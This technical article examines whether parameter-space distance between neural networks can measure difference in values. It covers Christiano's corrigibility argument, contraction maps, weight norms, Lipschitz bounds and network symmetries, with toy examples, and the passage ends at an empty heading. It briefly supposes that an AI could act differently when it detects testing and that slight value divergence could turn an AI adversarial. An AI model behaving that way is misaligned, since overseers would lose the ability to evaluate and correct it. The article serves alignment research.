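# Parameter-space distance between neural networks as a measure of difference in values

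## What a distance between values would have to do

Parameter-space distance compares two neural networks by their parameters, the numbers inside them, without running either network. It is easy to compute by subtracting one network's list of parameters from the other's and taking the length of the difference. It bears on AI safety because of arguments about AI systems that help build their own successors. According to these arguments, if each system has nearly the right values and works to bring its successor's values closer to the right ones, the remaining error should shrink with each generation. Checking or proving that claim requires a number for the error, and parameter-space distance is the most convenient candidate.

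### Weights, and a network with four of them

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, commonly relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, of which a large language model has billions. Put end to end, a network's weights form one long vector, θ. Each point in parameter space is one complete setting of the weights for a given architecture, meaning a fixed plan of layers and connections. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a young field that treats these points as data. One fact the field starts from is that many different points encode exactly the same function.

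Four weights are enough to show a good deal of what can go wrong. Take the network

f(x) = 2·relu(x) − relu(3x).

The network takes one number, x. The first neuron multiplies it by 1, and the output layer multiplies the result by 2. For the second neuron, the corresponding weights are 3 and −1, so θ = (1, 2, 3, −1). For positive x, the output is 2x − 3x = −x. For zero or negative x, both neurons give zero, so the output is zero.

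Suppose further training changes the last weight from −1 to −0.6 and leaves the others unchanged. For positive x, the output becomes 2x − 1.8x = 0.2x, so every positive input now gives a positive output instead of a negative one. If a system uses the network to approve requests when the output is above zero and refuse them when it is below, it now approves every request with a positive x, all of which it previously refused.

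Developers usually make such changes by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. This moves the model from one point in parameter space to another. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that trains fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many, but the product can still alter every entry. The weight distance for a LoRA update is therefore the size of the product, which can be large even when few values are trained.

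### Values, and why outputs are only evidence of them

Values here are a system's stable dispositions to prefer and pursue some outcomes over others across situations, including untested ones. Untested situations matter most because people who give a system more responsibility than it has had before care about what it will pursue in them, and its past outputs are only indirect evidence of that.

Testing only some inputs can miss differences between networks. The toy network and its altered version give exactly the same output for every x at or below zero, so a tester who tried only negative inputs would call them identical. Outputs also depend on both what a system pursues and what it can do. A model that gives bad medical advice may be ignorant, or it may be indifferent to the patient, and the advice reads the same either way. A system that can tell a test from real use may act differently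 in the two, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

The sampling problem is easy to produce on purpose. In *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) searched within a fixed Euclidean distance of trained image classifiers' weights for other weights that did well on one kind of picture and badly on another. One of their datasets, PACS, shows the same categories of object as photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For one classifier, they found nearby weights whose accuracy was more than 30% lower on the unseen style but roughly the same on a familiar one. A test of values has the same structure, with tested situations in place of the familiar style and untested situations in place of the unseen one, although image classifiers themselves have nothing worth calling values.

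### The argument that errors shrink

The best-known version of the optimistic argument is in *Corrigibility*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017). He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and correct their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. Most agents would prefer to build agents that share their own preferences, so an early distortion in those preferences persists or drifts further. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It need not know those preferences exactly, since even a rough model of the overseer is enough to predict that the overseer would want that model improved. Corrigible systems that start from different points in a neighbourhood therefore end up in the same place, and Christiano calls this neighbourhood a "basin of attraction".

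Christiano warns that the argument is informal, and it contains no metric, but two of its qualifications matter for choosing one. First, he grants that some "small" perturbations in the space of possible minds would still make an agent incorrigible, so the designer has to parametrise agents in a way that keeps the likely successors corrigible. Second, if an agent cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight divergence in values turns the two into adversaries, and corrigibility breaks down completely. A suitable distance would have to count such changes as large, even if they look small in some other description of the system.

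Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose objection Christiano discusses, doubts that corrigible behaviour would persist as systems become more intelligent. An AI that seemed corrigible below human level might develop extreme behaviour when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano disagrees about the role such principles would play in the system's reasoning. In the mathematical version of the argument, their dispute is over whether a single rate of correction holds for every generation.

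### Metric and contraction

A metric d assigns a non-negative number to every pair of things under three conditions:

- d(a,b) = d(b,a), so the order does not matter;
- d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c), the triangle inequality;
- d(a,b) = 0 only when a and b are identical.

If the last condition fails, so that different things can be at distance zero, d is a pseudometric. Any value distance will be a pseudometric on parameter space, because different weights can encode the same function and hence the same values. A distance based on a limited set of probes is also likely to be one. Zhang and colleagues prove that their distance between two data sources is a pseudometric. They define it as the largest difference between a classifier's error on one source and its error on the other, across a chosen set of classifiers. If the set contains only one classifier, and it makes no errors on either source,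 the distance is zero however different the sources are.

The claim that errors shrink becomes precise as a contraction. Let T be the process that turns one generation into the next. T is a contraction if there is a fixed number k below 1 such that, for all a and b,

d(T(a), T(b)) ≤ k·d(a,b).

Suppose the target, a system with exactly the intended values, is a fixed point of T, so that a perfect system would build a perfect successor. Then each generation's distance from the target is at most k times the previous generation's, and after n generations the distance is at most kⁿ times the original. With k = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten generations.

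The condition is stronger than requiring the error to fall at every step. An error of 1 + 1/n (2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on) falls at every step but never gets below 1, and the common factor k rules this out. The condition is also stronger than a basin of attraction, in which the path must end at the bottom but may climb on the way.

A contraction on an ordinary Euclidean space has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application of T leads there from anywhere. That point need not be the intended one, and if the process has a systematic bias, the generations converge just as smoothly on the wrong values. If each generation also adds a new error of at most e and shrinks the old error to k times its size, the surviving errors e, ke, k²e and so on add up to at most e/(1 − k). This bound is 2e for k = 0.5 and 10e for k = 0.9, and more generations do not lower it.

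A developer also can't measure the distance to the target network, because nobody has that network, but the triangle inequality gives an upper bound. The distance from generation n to the target is at most the distance from n to n + 1 plus the distance from n + 1 to the target. Because that last distance is at most k times the distance from n to the target, the distance from n to the target is at most the length of the step from n to n + 1 divided by 1 − k. With k = 0.5, a step of length 1 means that the distance before the step was at most 2. The developer can use this bound only if k is known and the process is a contraction towards the right target, and these conditions are most of what the developer wanted to establish.

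With weight distance, T may not even be defined. Subtracting one weight vector from another requires both to have the same length and each position to play the same role in both. If the successor has more layers or wider ones, the weight distance between it and its predecessor is undefined. Suppose the toy network gains a third neuron with input weight 5 and output weight 0, so that θ has six entries instead of four. Padding the old vector with two zeros would give a distance of 5, even though the network still computes the same function. The approach therefore applies at most to chains of systems with the same architecture, such as repeated fine-tunings of a single model.

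### Ways of measuring weight distance

There are several ways to measure the distance between two networks with the same architecture. The table gives five common measures, with their values for the change in the toy network from (1, 2, 3, −1) to (1, 2, 3, −0.6).

| Measure | Definition | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (L2) | square root of the sum of squared differences | 0.4 |
| Relative | Euclidean distance divided by the norm (length) of the starting vector | 0.103 |
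| L1 | sum of the absolute differences | 0.4 |
| Spectral | most that the change in one weight matrix can stretch a vector of length 1 | 0.4 (output layer) |
| Cosine similarity | dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their norms | 0.995 |

The starting vector has norm √(1 + 4 + 9 + 1) = √15, or about 3.87, so a move of 0.4 is about 10% of it. The new vector has norm √14.36, or about 3.79, and their dot product is 1 + 4 + 9 + 0.6 = 14.6. Dividing 14.6 by 3.87 × 3.79 gives a cosine of 0.995, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The networks look close by all of these measures, yet their outputs have opposite signs on every positive input.

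Only the Euclidean and L1 distances in the table are metrics on the full weight vector. Relative distance is not symmetric, since it is 10.3% from the original network to the altered one and 10.6% in the other direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a network and a copy with every weight doubled have a similarity of 1. One minus the cosine violates the triangle inequality, because a turn of 90 degrees gives a distance of 1, while the two 45-degree turns that make it up give only 0.29 each.

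L1, Euclidean and spectral distances are equal in the toy case because only one weight changed. They can differ when many weights change, and only the spectral distance depends on how coordinated the changes are. If every entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix changes by 0.001, the L1 distance is 1,000 and the Euclidean distance is 1, whatever the signs of the changes. If the changes all have the same sign, the spectral distance is also 1, because they add up on an input whose entries are all equal. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the spectral distance is about 0.06.

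In one small experiment, some measures of change predicted a side effect of training much better than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) first trained a three-layer network on images of digits and clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, under many different settings, and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, L1 weight change predicted this loss with a score of 0.34 and spectral change with 0.58. Weighting each squared difference by the Fisher matrix, which reflects how strongly the outputs respond to a weight, also gave 0.58. Some large weight changes did no damage, while some small ones did. KL divergence, a non-symmetric measure of how far the output probabilities had shifted, scored 0.96. Getting worse at classifying clothing is very different from a change in values,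 but in both cases training on one thing alters behaviour on another.

A different weakness of the Euclidean measure is that it adds up changes across layers, while the network multiplies them. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, start from the simplest possible case, f(x) = a·b·x. If a and b change by Δa and Δb, the relative change in the output is at most

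(1 + |Δa|/|a|)·(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1.

Changes to successive layers multiply, so two increases of 10% can raise the output by 21%, and sixteen can raise it by about 360%. Bernstein and colleagues prove a bound with this product structure for layered networks that share an architecture, and they propose measuring each layer's change relative to that layer's size. When they perturbed trained networks, the loss and its gradient deteriorated roughly exponentially in the 16-layer network and much more mildly in the 2-layer one.

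The theorem assumes that no layer distorts its inputs too unevenly and that the nonlinear function always passes on some share of its input, which, strictly speaking, relu does not. The toy network shows why assumptions like these are needed. Its output layer changes by 18% of its size, but its output changes by 120%, because the original output was a small difference between two larger terms. A layer-by-layer measure is better than a single overall length, but it does not account for this kind of cancellation.

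### How much behaviour can change per unit of weight

So no choice of norm makes weight distance equal to value distance. A weaker relation might still be enough, in which value distance is at most M times weight distance, where M is the upper constant.

Under mild conditions, the distance between two networks' weights puts a ceiling on the difference between their outputs, as opposed to their values. If the output on every input changes by at most L per unit of weight distance, then, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the average difference in output over any distribution of inputs is also at most L times the weight distance. A map with such a limit is called Lipschitz, and L is its Lipschitz constant. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (2019) explains that the map from weights to functions is Lipschitz only locally. Nearby weights give nearby functions on bounded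 sets of inputs, but no single L works for the whole of parameter space.

The toy network shows why. The last weight multiplies 3x, so changing it by 0.4 changes the output by 1.2x. If the second neuron's input weight were 300, the same change would move the output by 120x. The effect of changing a weight is proportional to the weights it is multiplied by. For weight vectors of norm at most R and inputs between −1 and 1, the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights is at most R. In the example, the output changed by at most 3 per unit of weight distance, which is within the bound of 4 for R = 4.

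With more layers the leverage compounds. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, quote an explicit constant for fully connected relu networks with L layers (L now counts layers), at most W neurons in a layer, and weight matrices whose size, in a suitable norm, is at most R:

output difference ≤ (W·‖x‖ + 1)·W·L²·R^(L−1) × (largest change in any single weight).

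Here ‖x‖ is the largest entry of the input. The toy network has W = 2, L = 2 and R = 3, so the constant at x = 1 is 72. The bound on the change in output is then 28.8, while the true change is 1.2. For a network with 30 layers of 1,000 neurons and R = 2, the constant is about 5 × 10¹⁷. This M is finite, but it is so large that the bound gives almost no information about any update a developer would make.

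Much of the slack in the bound comes from measuring distance in raw weights. Multiplying a relu neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, but can make the weight distance arbitrarily large and the bound arbitrarily loose. Gonon and colleagues avoid this by comparing the products of weights along each path from input to output. The toy network has two paths, with products 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × (−1) = −3 before the change, and 2 and −1.8 after it. The total difference is 1.2, which is also their theorem's bound on the output difference for inputs up to 1. The theorem requires that no weight changes sign. It covers many modern image networks but not attention, the central mechanism in language models.

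All this concerns outputs, and the further step from outputs to values can fail. It fails for the earlier system that approves when the output is positive and refuses when it is negative. The slope for positive x is 2 plus 3 times the last weight, which crosses zero when that weight is −2/3. At −0.67 the system refuses everything, and at −0.66 it approves everything. The same reversal happens between any two weights on either side of −2/3, however close they are, so a value distance that counts reversed decisions has no finite M here. If the system instead approved with a probability that rose smoothly with the output, its behavior would change gradually and M would be finite again. Whether M is finite therefore depends partly on the value distance one picks. Assuming a finite M is safer for graded tendencies than for all-or-nothing commitments, and the adversarial break that Christiano describes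 looks more like the latter.

### Two bounds, and what they guarantee

Suppose a finite M does exist, and suppose there is also a lower constant m above zero, the least that value distance can amount to per unit of weight distance. For any two weight settings in the region of interest,

m·(weight distance) ≤ value distance ≤ M·(weight distance).

Let wₙ be the weight distance between generation n and the target, and vₙ the value distance. If weights contract by k in each generation, then wₙ ≤ kⁿ·w₀. The upper bound turns this into vₙ ≤ M·kⁿ·w₀. The lower bound, applied to the first generation, gives w₀ ≤ v₀/m. Together,

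vₙ ≤ (M/m)·kⁿ·v₀.

The value gap after n generations is at most (M/m)·kⁿ times the first gap. The gap shrinks toward zero in the long run because kⁿ does, but a large M/m can delay this for a long time. With k = 0.5 and M/m = 100, the value gap may grow 50-fold in a single generation. After six generations it could still be 1.56 times the original, and only after seven is it certain to be smaller, at most 0.78 times the original. With slower correction, at k = 0.9, that certainty takes 44 generations. The value gap is certain to fall in every generation only if k is below m/M, which is 0.01 here.

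These are worst cases, but they can occur. For example, a system might have two weights, with errors in the first counting 100 times as heavily for values as errors in the second, and a process that halves the error each generation and also turns it by a right angle. If the system starts one unit off in the second weight, the value gap is 1. The next generation is half a unit off in the first weight, so the gap is 50. Over the following six generations, the gap is 0.25, 12.5, 0.06, 3.1, 0.02 and 0.78. A developer who measured only the weights would see the error halve steadily and miss that the value gap rises sharply every other generation.

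For real networks, m is zero over the whole of parameter space. Reordering a network's hidden neurons changes its weights but not its function, so the value distance is zero while the weight distance is positive. Choosing the equivalent weights that are closest together does not fully fix this. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that there are sequences of networks whose functions approach zero uniformly while every choice of weights for them grows without bound. Two networks can therefore compute almost the same function even when no weights for one are near any weights for the other.

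With m = 0 the ratio M/m is infinite and the last inequality is empty. The line before it survives:

vₙ ≤ M·kⁿ·w₀.

If M is finite and the weights converge on the target's, the values converge on the target's values too. But a shrinking weight gap no longer implies that the value gap shrinks at each step. If the second weight in the two-weight example had no effect on values, the first four generations would have value gaps of 0, 50, 0 and 12.5, even though the weight error would still halve each time. In general, no number of generations is enough to guarantee that the system is closer to the intended values than it was at the start.

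The surviving bound does imply that the gap will eventually fall below any fixed tolerance, but the number of generations this takes depends on M. Suppose the constant is 5 × 10¹⁷, as for the 30-layer network, value distance is measured by output difference, and the initial weight gap is 1. If the error halves every generation, the bound falls below 0.01 at generation 66.

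## Networks with different weights and identical behaviour

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same on every input. Symmetries force the lower constant m to zero. Some preserve lengths in parameter space and others stretch them, and whether a simple repair of weight distance works depends largely on this difference.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

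If two neurons in a hidden layer trade places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. In the toy network, the swap turns θ = (1, 2, 3, −1) into (3, −1, 1, 2). The entries change by 2, −3, −2 and 3, so the weights move by √26, or about 5.1, and no output changes. The edit that reversed every decision on positive inputs moved the weights by only 0.4.

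A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and each hidden layer can be reordered independently. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small image models with six layers of 512 neurons each. The number of orderings has 1,167 digits for one layer and 7,000 digits for all six together.

Multiplying a relu neuron's incoming weights by any positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, because relu(cz) = c·relu(z). With c = 100, the toy network's first neuron goes from (1, 2) to (100, 0.02), a distance of about 99. With c = 1.001, it moves about 0.002.

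Most current language models do not use ReLU, but many can still be rescaled without changing their behaviour. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives the example of SwiGLU, the feed-forward layer in Llama-style models. In SwiGLU, the output of one matrix is multiplied by a separate gate and then passed to another matrix. Scaling a row of weights in the first matrix by c and the matching weights in the last one by 1/c leaves the layer's output exactly the same. Some compression tools rescale adjacent layers in this way to even out their ranges before rounding the weights.

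### Rotations and invertible maps in transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens through parallel units called heads, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from the stream and add their results to it. Theus and colleagues sort the symmetries of these parts into four classes.

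| Class | What it allows | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reordering units | feed-forward neurons |
| Semi-permutation | reordering units and splitting one into fractions | attention heads, and feed-forward neurons with relu |
| Orthogonal | rotating or reflecting a vector | residual stream |
| Invertible | any linear map that has an inverse | inside each attention head |

Splitting one ReLU neuron into two can leave the network's output unchanged, because relu(z) = relu(0.3z) + relu(0.7z). This requires a wider layer or a spare neuron to overwrite.

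Whether rotating the residual stream can leave a model's behaviour unchanged depends on how the model normalises the stream. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, and rotation doesn't change that size. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to adjust the weights when an orthogonal matrix Q rotates the stream from x to Qx. A matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes W_in·Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation before any nonlinear step, and a matrix W_out that writes to it becomes Q·W_out. All layers must use the same Q because they add to the same stream. *ConQuR* (2026) adds that RMSNorm's learned scale factors first have to move into the neighbouring matrices. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which removes the component along one fixed direction, so most rotations would change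 its result. Theus and colleagues solve this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too.

The simplest case is to reverse every sign in the residual stream. In a transformer with RMSNorm and no bias terms, this means multiplying every weight matrix by −1. The minus signs cancel when a layer reads from the stream, and each layer's output is reversed to match the stream, so the model gives exactly the same answers as before. Treated as a single vector, the new matrices have a cosine similarity of −1 with the originals and are twice the vector's length away from them, the greatest distance possible between two vectors of that length.

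Engineers rotate real models to compress them. Quantization stores weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers) with fewer bits, and a few unusually large entries make the rounding coarse for the rest. A rotation can spread out such an entry, for example by turning (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length and half the maximum. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes how the method QuaRot inserts one rotation into the residual stream and merges it into the adjacent matrices, so most of the rotation adds no computation when the model runs. According to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), QuaRot allows 4-bit inference on LLaMA and OPT models with minimal loss of accuracy.

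The rounding changes the function slightly, but the rotation before it does not, and the rotation accounts for nearly all of the weight distance. For a matrix W,

‖W − WQ‖² = 2‖W‖² − 2⟨W, WQ⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product of the entries. If Q is random, with Q and −Q equally likely, the last term averages zero. The rotated matrix is then typically about 1.4 times ‖W‖ away from the original, as far as an unrelated random matrix of the same size would be.

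In each attention head, one matrix W_Q turns a token's vector into a query and another, W_K, turns it into a key. The dot products of queries and keys set how much each token draws on the others. These scores depend only on the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ, so they stay the same if W_Q is replaced by W_Q·U and W_Kᵀ by U⁻¹·W_Kᵀ, where U can be any invertible matrix, not only a rotation. The matrices that produce a head's values and outputs can be changed in the same way, and so can the two thin matrices in LoRA, which matter only through their product. Comparing two LoRA updates factor by factor is therefore meaningless.

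Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that many current models have fewer of these symmetries. In the original form of attention, the invertible maps and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries for all but a negligible set of weights. But many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. Because these rotations sit between W_Q and W_K, U cancels only if it rotates and scales each pair separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, that leaves 128 adjustable numbers in U instead of 16,384. The invertible map for the value and output matrices still has all 16,384.

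### Measuring between classes of equivalent networks

Under each of these symmetries, two networks that compute the same function can be a positive distance apart in weight space, so weight distance is not a metric on functions. Restricting the comparison to a small region of parameter space does not always make m positive. A small enough region around the toy network contains none of its reordered copies, but every region around it, however small, contains rescaled copies.

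An obvious fix is to measure the distance between classes of weight settings instead of between individual settings. A network's class contains every weight setting that can be obtained by applying the network's symmetries to its weights. Han and colleagues call the set of these classes the quotient space. The distance between two classes is the shortest distance between a member of one and a member of the other.

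For reorderings this works. Write Pb for network b with its neurons reordered by P, and let D(a,b) be the minimum of ‖a − Pb‖ over all P. Reordering only moves entries around, so ‖Pa − Pb‖ = ‖a − b‖, and the three conditions for a metric follow:

- Undoing P on both sides gives ‖a − Pb‖ = ‖P⁻¹a − b‖, so D is symmetric.
- There are finitely many orderings, so one of them attains the minimum. If the minimum is zero, then a = Pb, and the two networks belong to the same class.
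- Let P be the best reordering of b to match a, and R the best reordering of c to match b. Then ‖a − PRc‖ ≤ ‖a − Pb‖ + ‖Pb − PRc‖. The last term equals ‖b − Rc‖, so the right-hand side is D(a,b) + D(b,c). D(a,c) is no larger than the left-hand side, which gives the triangle inequality.

Rotations of the residual stream also pass. *Isometry Group of Gromov–Hausdorff Space* (2018) proves the general result for symmetries that preserve distances and form a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) collection. Rotations and reflections meet both conditions.

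The swapped toy network is now at distance zero from the original, as it should be. The altered network, which approves what the original refuses, is still only 0.4 away because the original ordering is already the best match. Removing symmetries can only shorten distances, so it doesn't help detect small changes in weights that have large effects on behaviour.

### Why rescaling breaks the repair

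Rescaling does not preserve distances, so minimising the distance over equivalent weights fails to distinguish neurons that behave differently. Suppose two relu neurons have positive input weights, and the product of input and output weight is p for one and q for the other. Without changing their behaviour, we can rescale their weights to (c, p/c) and (c, q/c) for any c > 0. The distance between them is then |p − q|/c, which tends to zero as c grows, whatever p and q are.

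The toy network and its altered version differ only in their second neuron, where the products are −3 and −1.8. With c = 1,200, these neurons become (1200, −0.0025) and (1200, −0.0015), which are 0.001 apart. This gap shrinks toward zero as c grows, so the shortest distance between the class that refuses every positive input and the class that approves every one is zero.

The class distance can also be zero when neurons have many inputs. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases, rescaling can set every outgoing weight to N or −N. The incoming weights then shrink in proportion to 1/N, so they approach zero as N grows. Any two such networks with the same number of positive outgoing weights and the same number of negative ones therefore have a class distance of zero, even if they have learned unrelated tasks.

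All the rescaled versions of a neuron whose weights u and v have product p lie on the hyperbola uv = p, and different hyperbolas approach each other far from the origin. *Banach-like metrics and metrics of compact sets* (2007) gives compact classes as a sufficient condition for ruling this out, but a hyperbola is unbounded and therefore not compact.

The triangle inequality also fails, as with the one-neuron networks A = relu(x), B = −relu(x) and C = −relu(−x), whose weights are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1).

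- A and B can be written as (c, 1/c) and (c, −1/c), which are 2/c apart, so their class distance is zero.
- B and C can be written as (1/c, −c) and (−1/c, −c), also 2/c apart, so theirs is zero as well.
- Every version of A has two positive weights and every version of C has two negative ones, and no two versions are closer than √8, or about 2.83.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) runs into the same problem when it extends Euclidean distance to classes of parameters, so it uses a more complicated definition. The general construction in *Alexandrov geometry* (2019) takes the largest pseudometric that never exceeds the original distance. This restores the triangle inequality but merges classes that were distinct. Here it puts A and C at distance zero, because both are at distance zero from B.

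### Choosing one representative

A better fix is to pick one member of each class by a rule and compare only those members. For a neuron with positive input weight u and output weight v, a natural rule is balance, which makes the two weights equal in size. If the product is p > 0, the representative is (√p, √p), and two such neurons are

√2·|√p − √q|

apart. If the product is negative, the output weight takes a minus sign and the formula uses absolute values. This is ordinary Euclidean distance between unique points, so it satisfies all the conditions for a metric on these classes, and it cannot collapse. Reordering keeps balanced networks balanced, so taking the minimum over orderings still gives a metric. The toy network and its altered version are now √2·(√3 − √1.8) ≈ 0.55 apart, however either of them was written.

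The balanced version is also the shortest weight vector in its class, because u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, with equality only when |u| = |v|. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, so pushes networks towards balance. Kim examined eight public models and found that scales between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance their paired matrices. Rescaling therefore probably accounts for little of the weight distance between networks like these, unless a tool has rescaled them.

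Balance is one possible rule among several. Gonon and colleagues consider taking the minimum over all rescalings but warn that it may be hard to compute. One of their alternatives scales each hidden neuron's incoming weights to total length 1 and moves the scale into the next layer. Under that rule the toy neurons become (1, 2) and (1, −3), the altered second neuron becomes (1, −1.8), and the distance is 1.2. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) normalises each neuron's weight vector, matches the neurons of the two networks, and measures angles along spheres instead of straight-line distances. It also fixes the length of the last layer, and so ignores the overall scale of the output. The distance for the same change to the toy network is therefore 0.4, 0.55 or 1.2, depending on the convention, and the symmetries give no reason to prefer one of these numbers as a distance between values.

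The choice of representative also affects training. A contraction on classes must send equivalent networks to equivalent networks, since two starting points at distance zero have to stay at distance zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, does not do this for rescaled networks. To lower a neuron's product uv, it changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u:

u → u − s·v,  v → v − s·u.

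After a training step with s = 0.01, the neuron (1, 2) has a product of 1.95, while the equivalent neuron (100, 0.02) has a product of −98. Two networks that behaved identically before the step therefore behave very differently after it. If successors come from further training, the map T from one generation to the next is not well defined on classes of equivalent networks unless the developer rebalances the weights before each round.

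Kim found a similar effect in pruning, which removes the parts of a network rated least important. Two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions but had differently scaled attention heads. After the same gradient-based rule pruned 22 heads from each, their accuracies were 50.92% and 94.84%. Balancing the weights first made the pruning decisions agree in every test Kim ran.

### How matching is computed

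For a single hidden layer, finding the best ordering is an assignment problem. A table lists the mismatch between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the complete pairing with the smallest total mismatch in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width. With several layers, the best order for one depends on the order chosen for its neighbours. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, note that the joint problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Practical algorithms improve one layer at a time or relax the problem, and the distance they find is an upper limit on the true class distance.

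Theus and colleagues extend this to transformers. They match feed-forward neurons layer by layer. They match attention heads by comparing the products of the paired matrices, which the invertible maps leave unchanged, and then solving an assignment problem. For the residual stream, they use the singular value decomposition to find the exact rotation that brings one model's weights closest to the other's. They can also match models of different widths by mapping the narrower stream into the wider one, which makes weight distance meaningful in some cases where the weights can't be subtracted directly. Another of their methods trains the transformations to lower the loss of a blend of the two networks, not to compute a distance.

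Tran and colleagues object that this approach overlooks the symmetries inside the heads. In the original form of attention, a distance can account for these symmetries by comparing products such as W_Q·W_Kᵀ. With rotary encoding, this comparison would treat some heads that behave differently as identical, because an invertible U that mixes the rotary pairs leaves W_Q·W_Kᵀ unchanged but alters the attention scores.

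Even a good matching leaves most of the distance in place. Ito and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and measured the Euclidean distance before and after reordering. The averages over five trials were:

| Network and dataset | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% |
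| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% |

After the best available reordering of their neurons, two networks trained for the same task on the same data remain at 80% to 93% of their original distance, though the search may have missed orderings that would bring them closer. Ito and colleagues found that matching mainly aligned the directions in which each layer's weights stretch their input most, which are also the directions that most influence the layer's output. Much of the remaining distance lies in directions that affect the output less, but Euclidean distance counts all directions equally.

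*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) compares when neurons are active instead of comparing weights directly. It normalises the scale of each ReLU neuron, then records which of a large sample of inputs activate it. The distance between two neurons is the share of inputs that activate only one of them, out of all the inputs that activate at least one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total distance, and the average distance across pairs is the distance between the layers, from 0 to 1. Two networks with 32 hidden neurons each, both about 99% accurate at telling whether a point lies inside an ellipse, were 0.17 apart, although their weights looked quite different. Distances between paired neurons ranged from 0.004 to 0.83.

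The measure ignores reordering and rescaling, as intended, but it also ignores outgoing weights. Both neurons of the toy network are active exactly when x is positive, before and after the alteration, so the layer distance between the system that refuses and the system that approves is zero. The measure can also break the triangle inequality when layers differ in size, because it ignores unmatched neurons. For example, a layer with neurons r and s is at distance zero from a layer with only r and from a layer with only s, but the two single-neuron layers can be far apart.

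### Equivalent networks that no matching connects

Some networks compute the same function without being related by any of these symmetries. A ReLU neuron in the second hidden layer that has no bias and only negative incoming weights always outputs zero, because its inputs from the ReLU layer below are never negative. Its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function. Likewise, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values.

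Duplicated neurons leave a similar gap, and the toy network contains a pair. Both neurons are active for positive x, so only the sum of their products matters, 2 − 3 = −1. Products of 102 and −103 give the same function, but after balancing and optimal reordering, this version is still about 17 away from the original. That is 31 times as far as the altered network that reverses every decision. Products of 2 + t and −3 − t give the same function for every t, so there are also equivalent networks arbitrarily close to the original, and m is still zero in every neighbourhood.

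In networks with many inputs, exact duplicates are rare, and theorems usually exclude them. The theorem that Tran and colleagues start from assumes that no two heads have the same query-key product. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) defines its metric only on "regular" weight settings, where the known symmetries account for every direction that leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. Kutomanov filters out neurons that are never active or always active and merges those with identical activity. This helps, but a neuron that is inactive on a sample of inputs may be active on others. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) use networks with only three hidden neurons to prove that no finite set of test inputs is enough to determine whether two ReLU networks are equivalent.

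### Changing the coordinates instead

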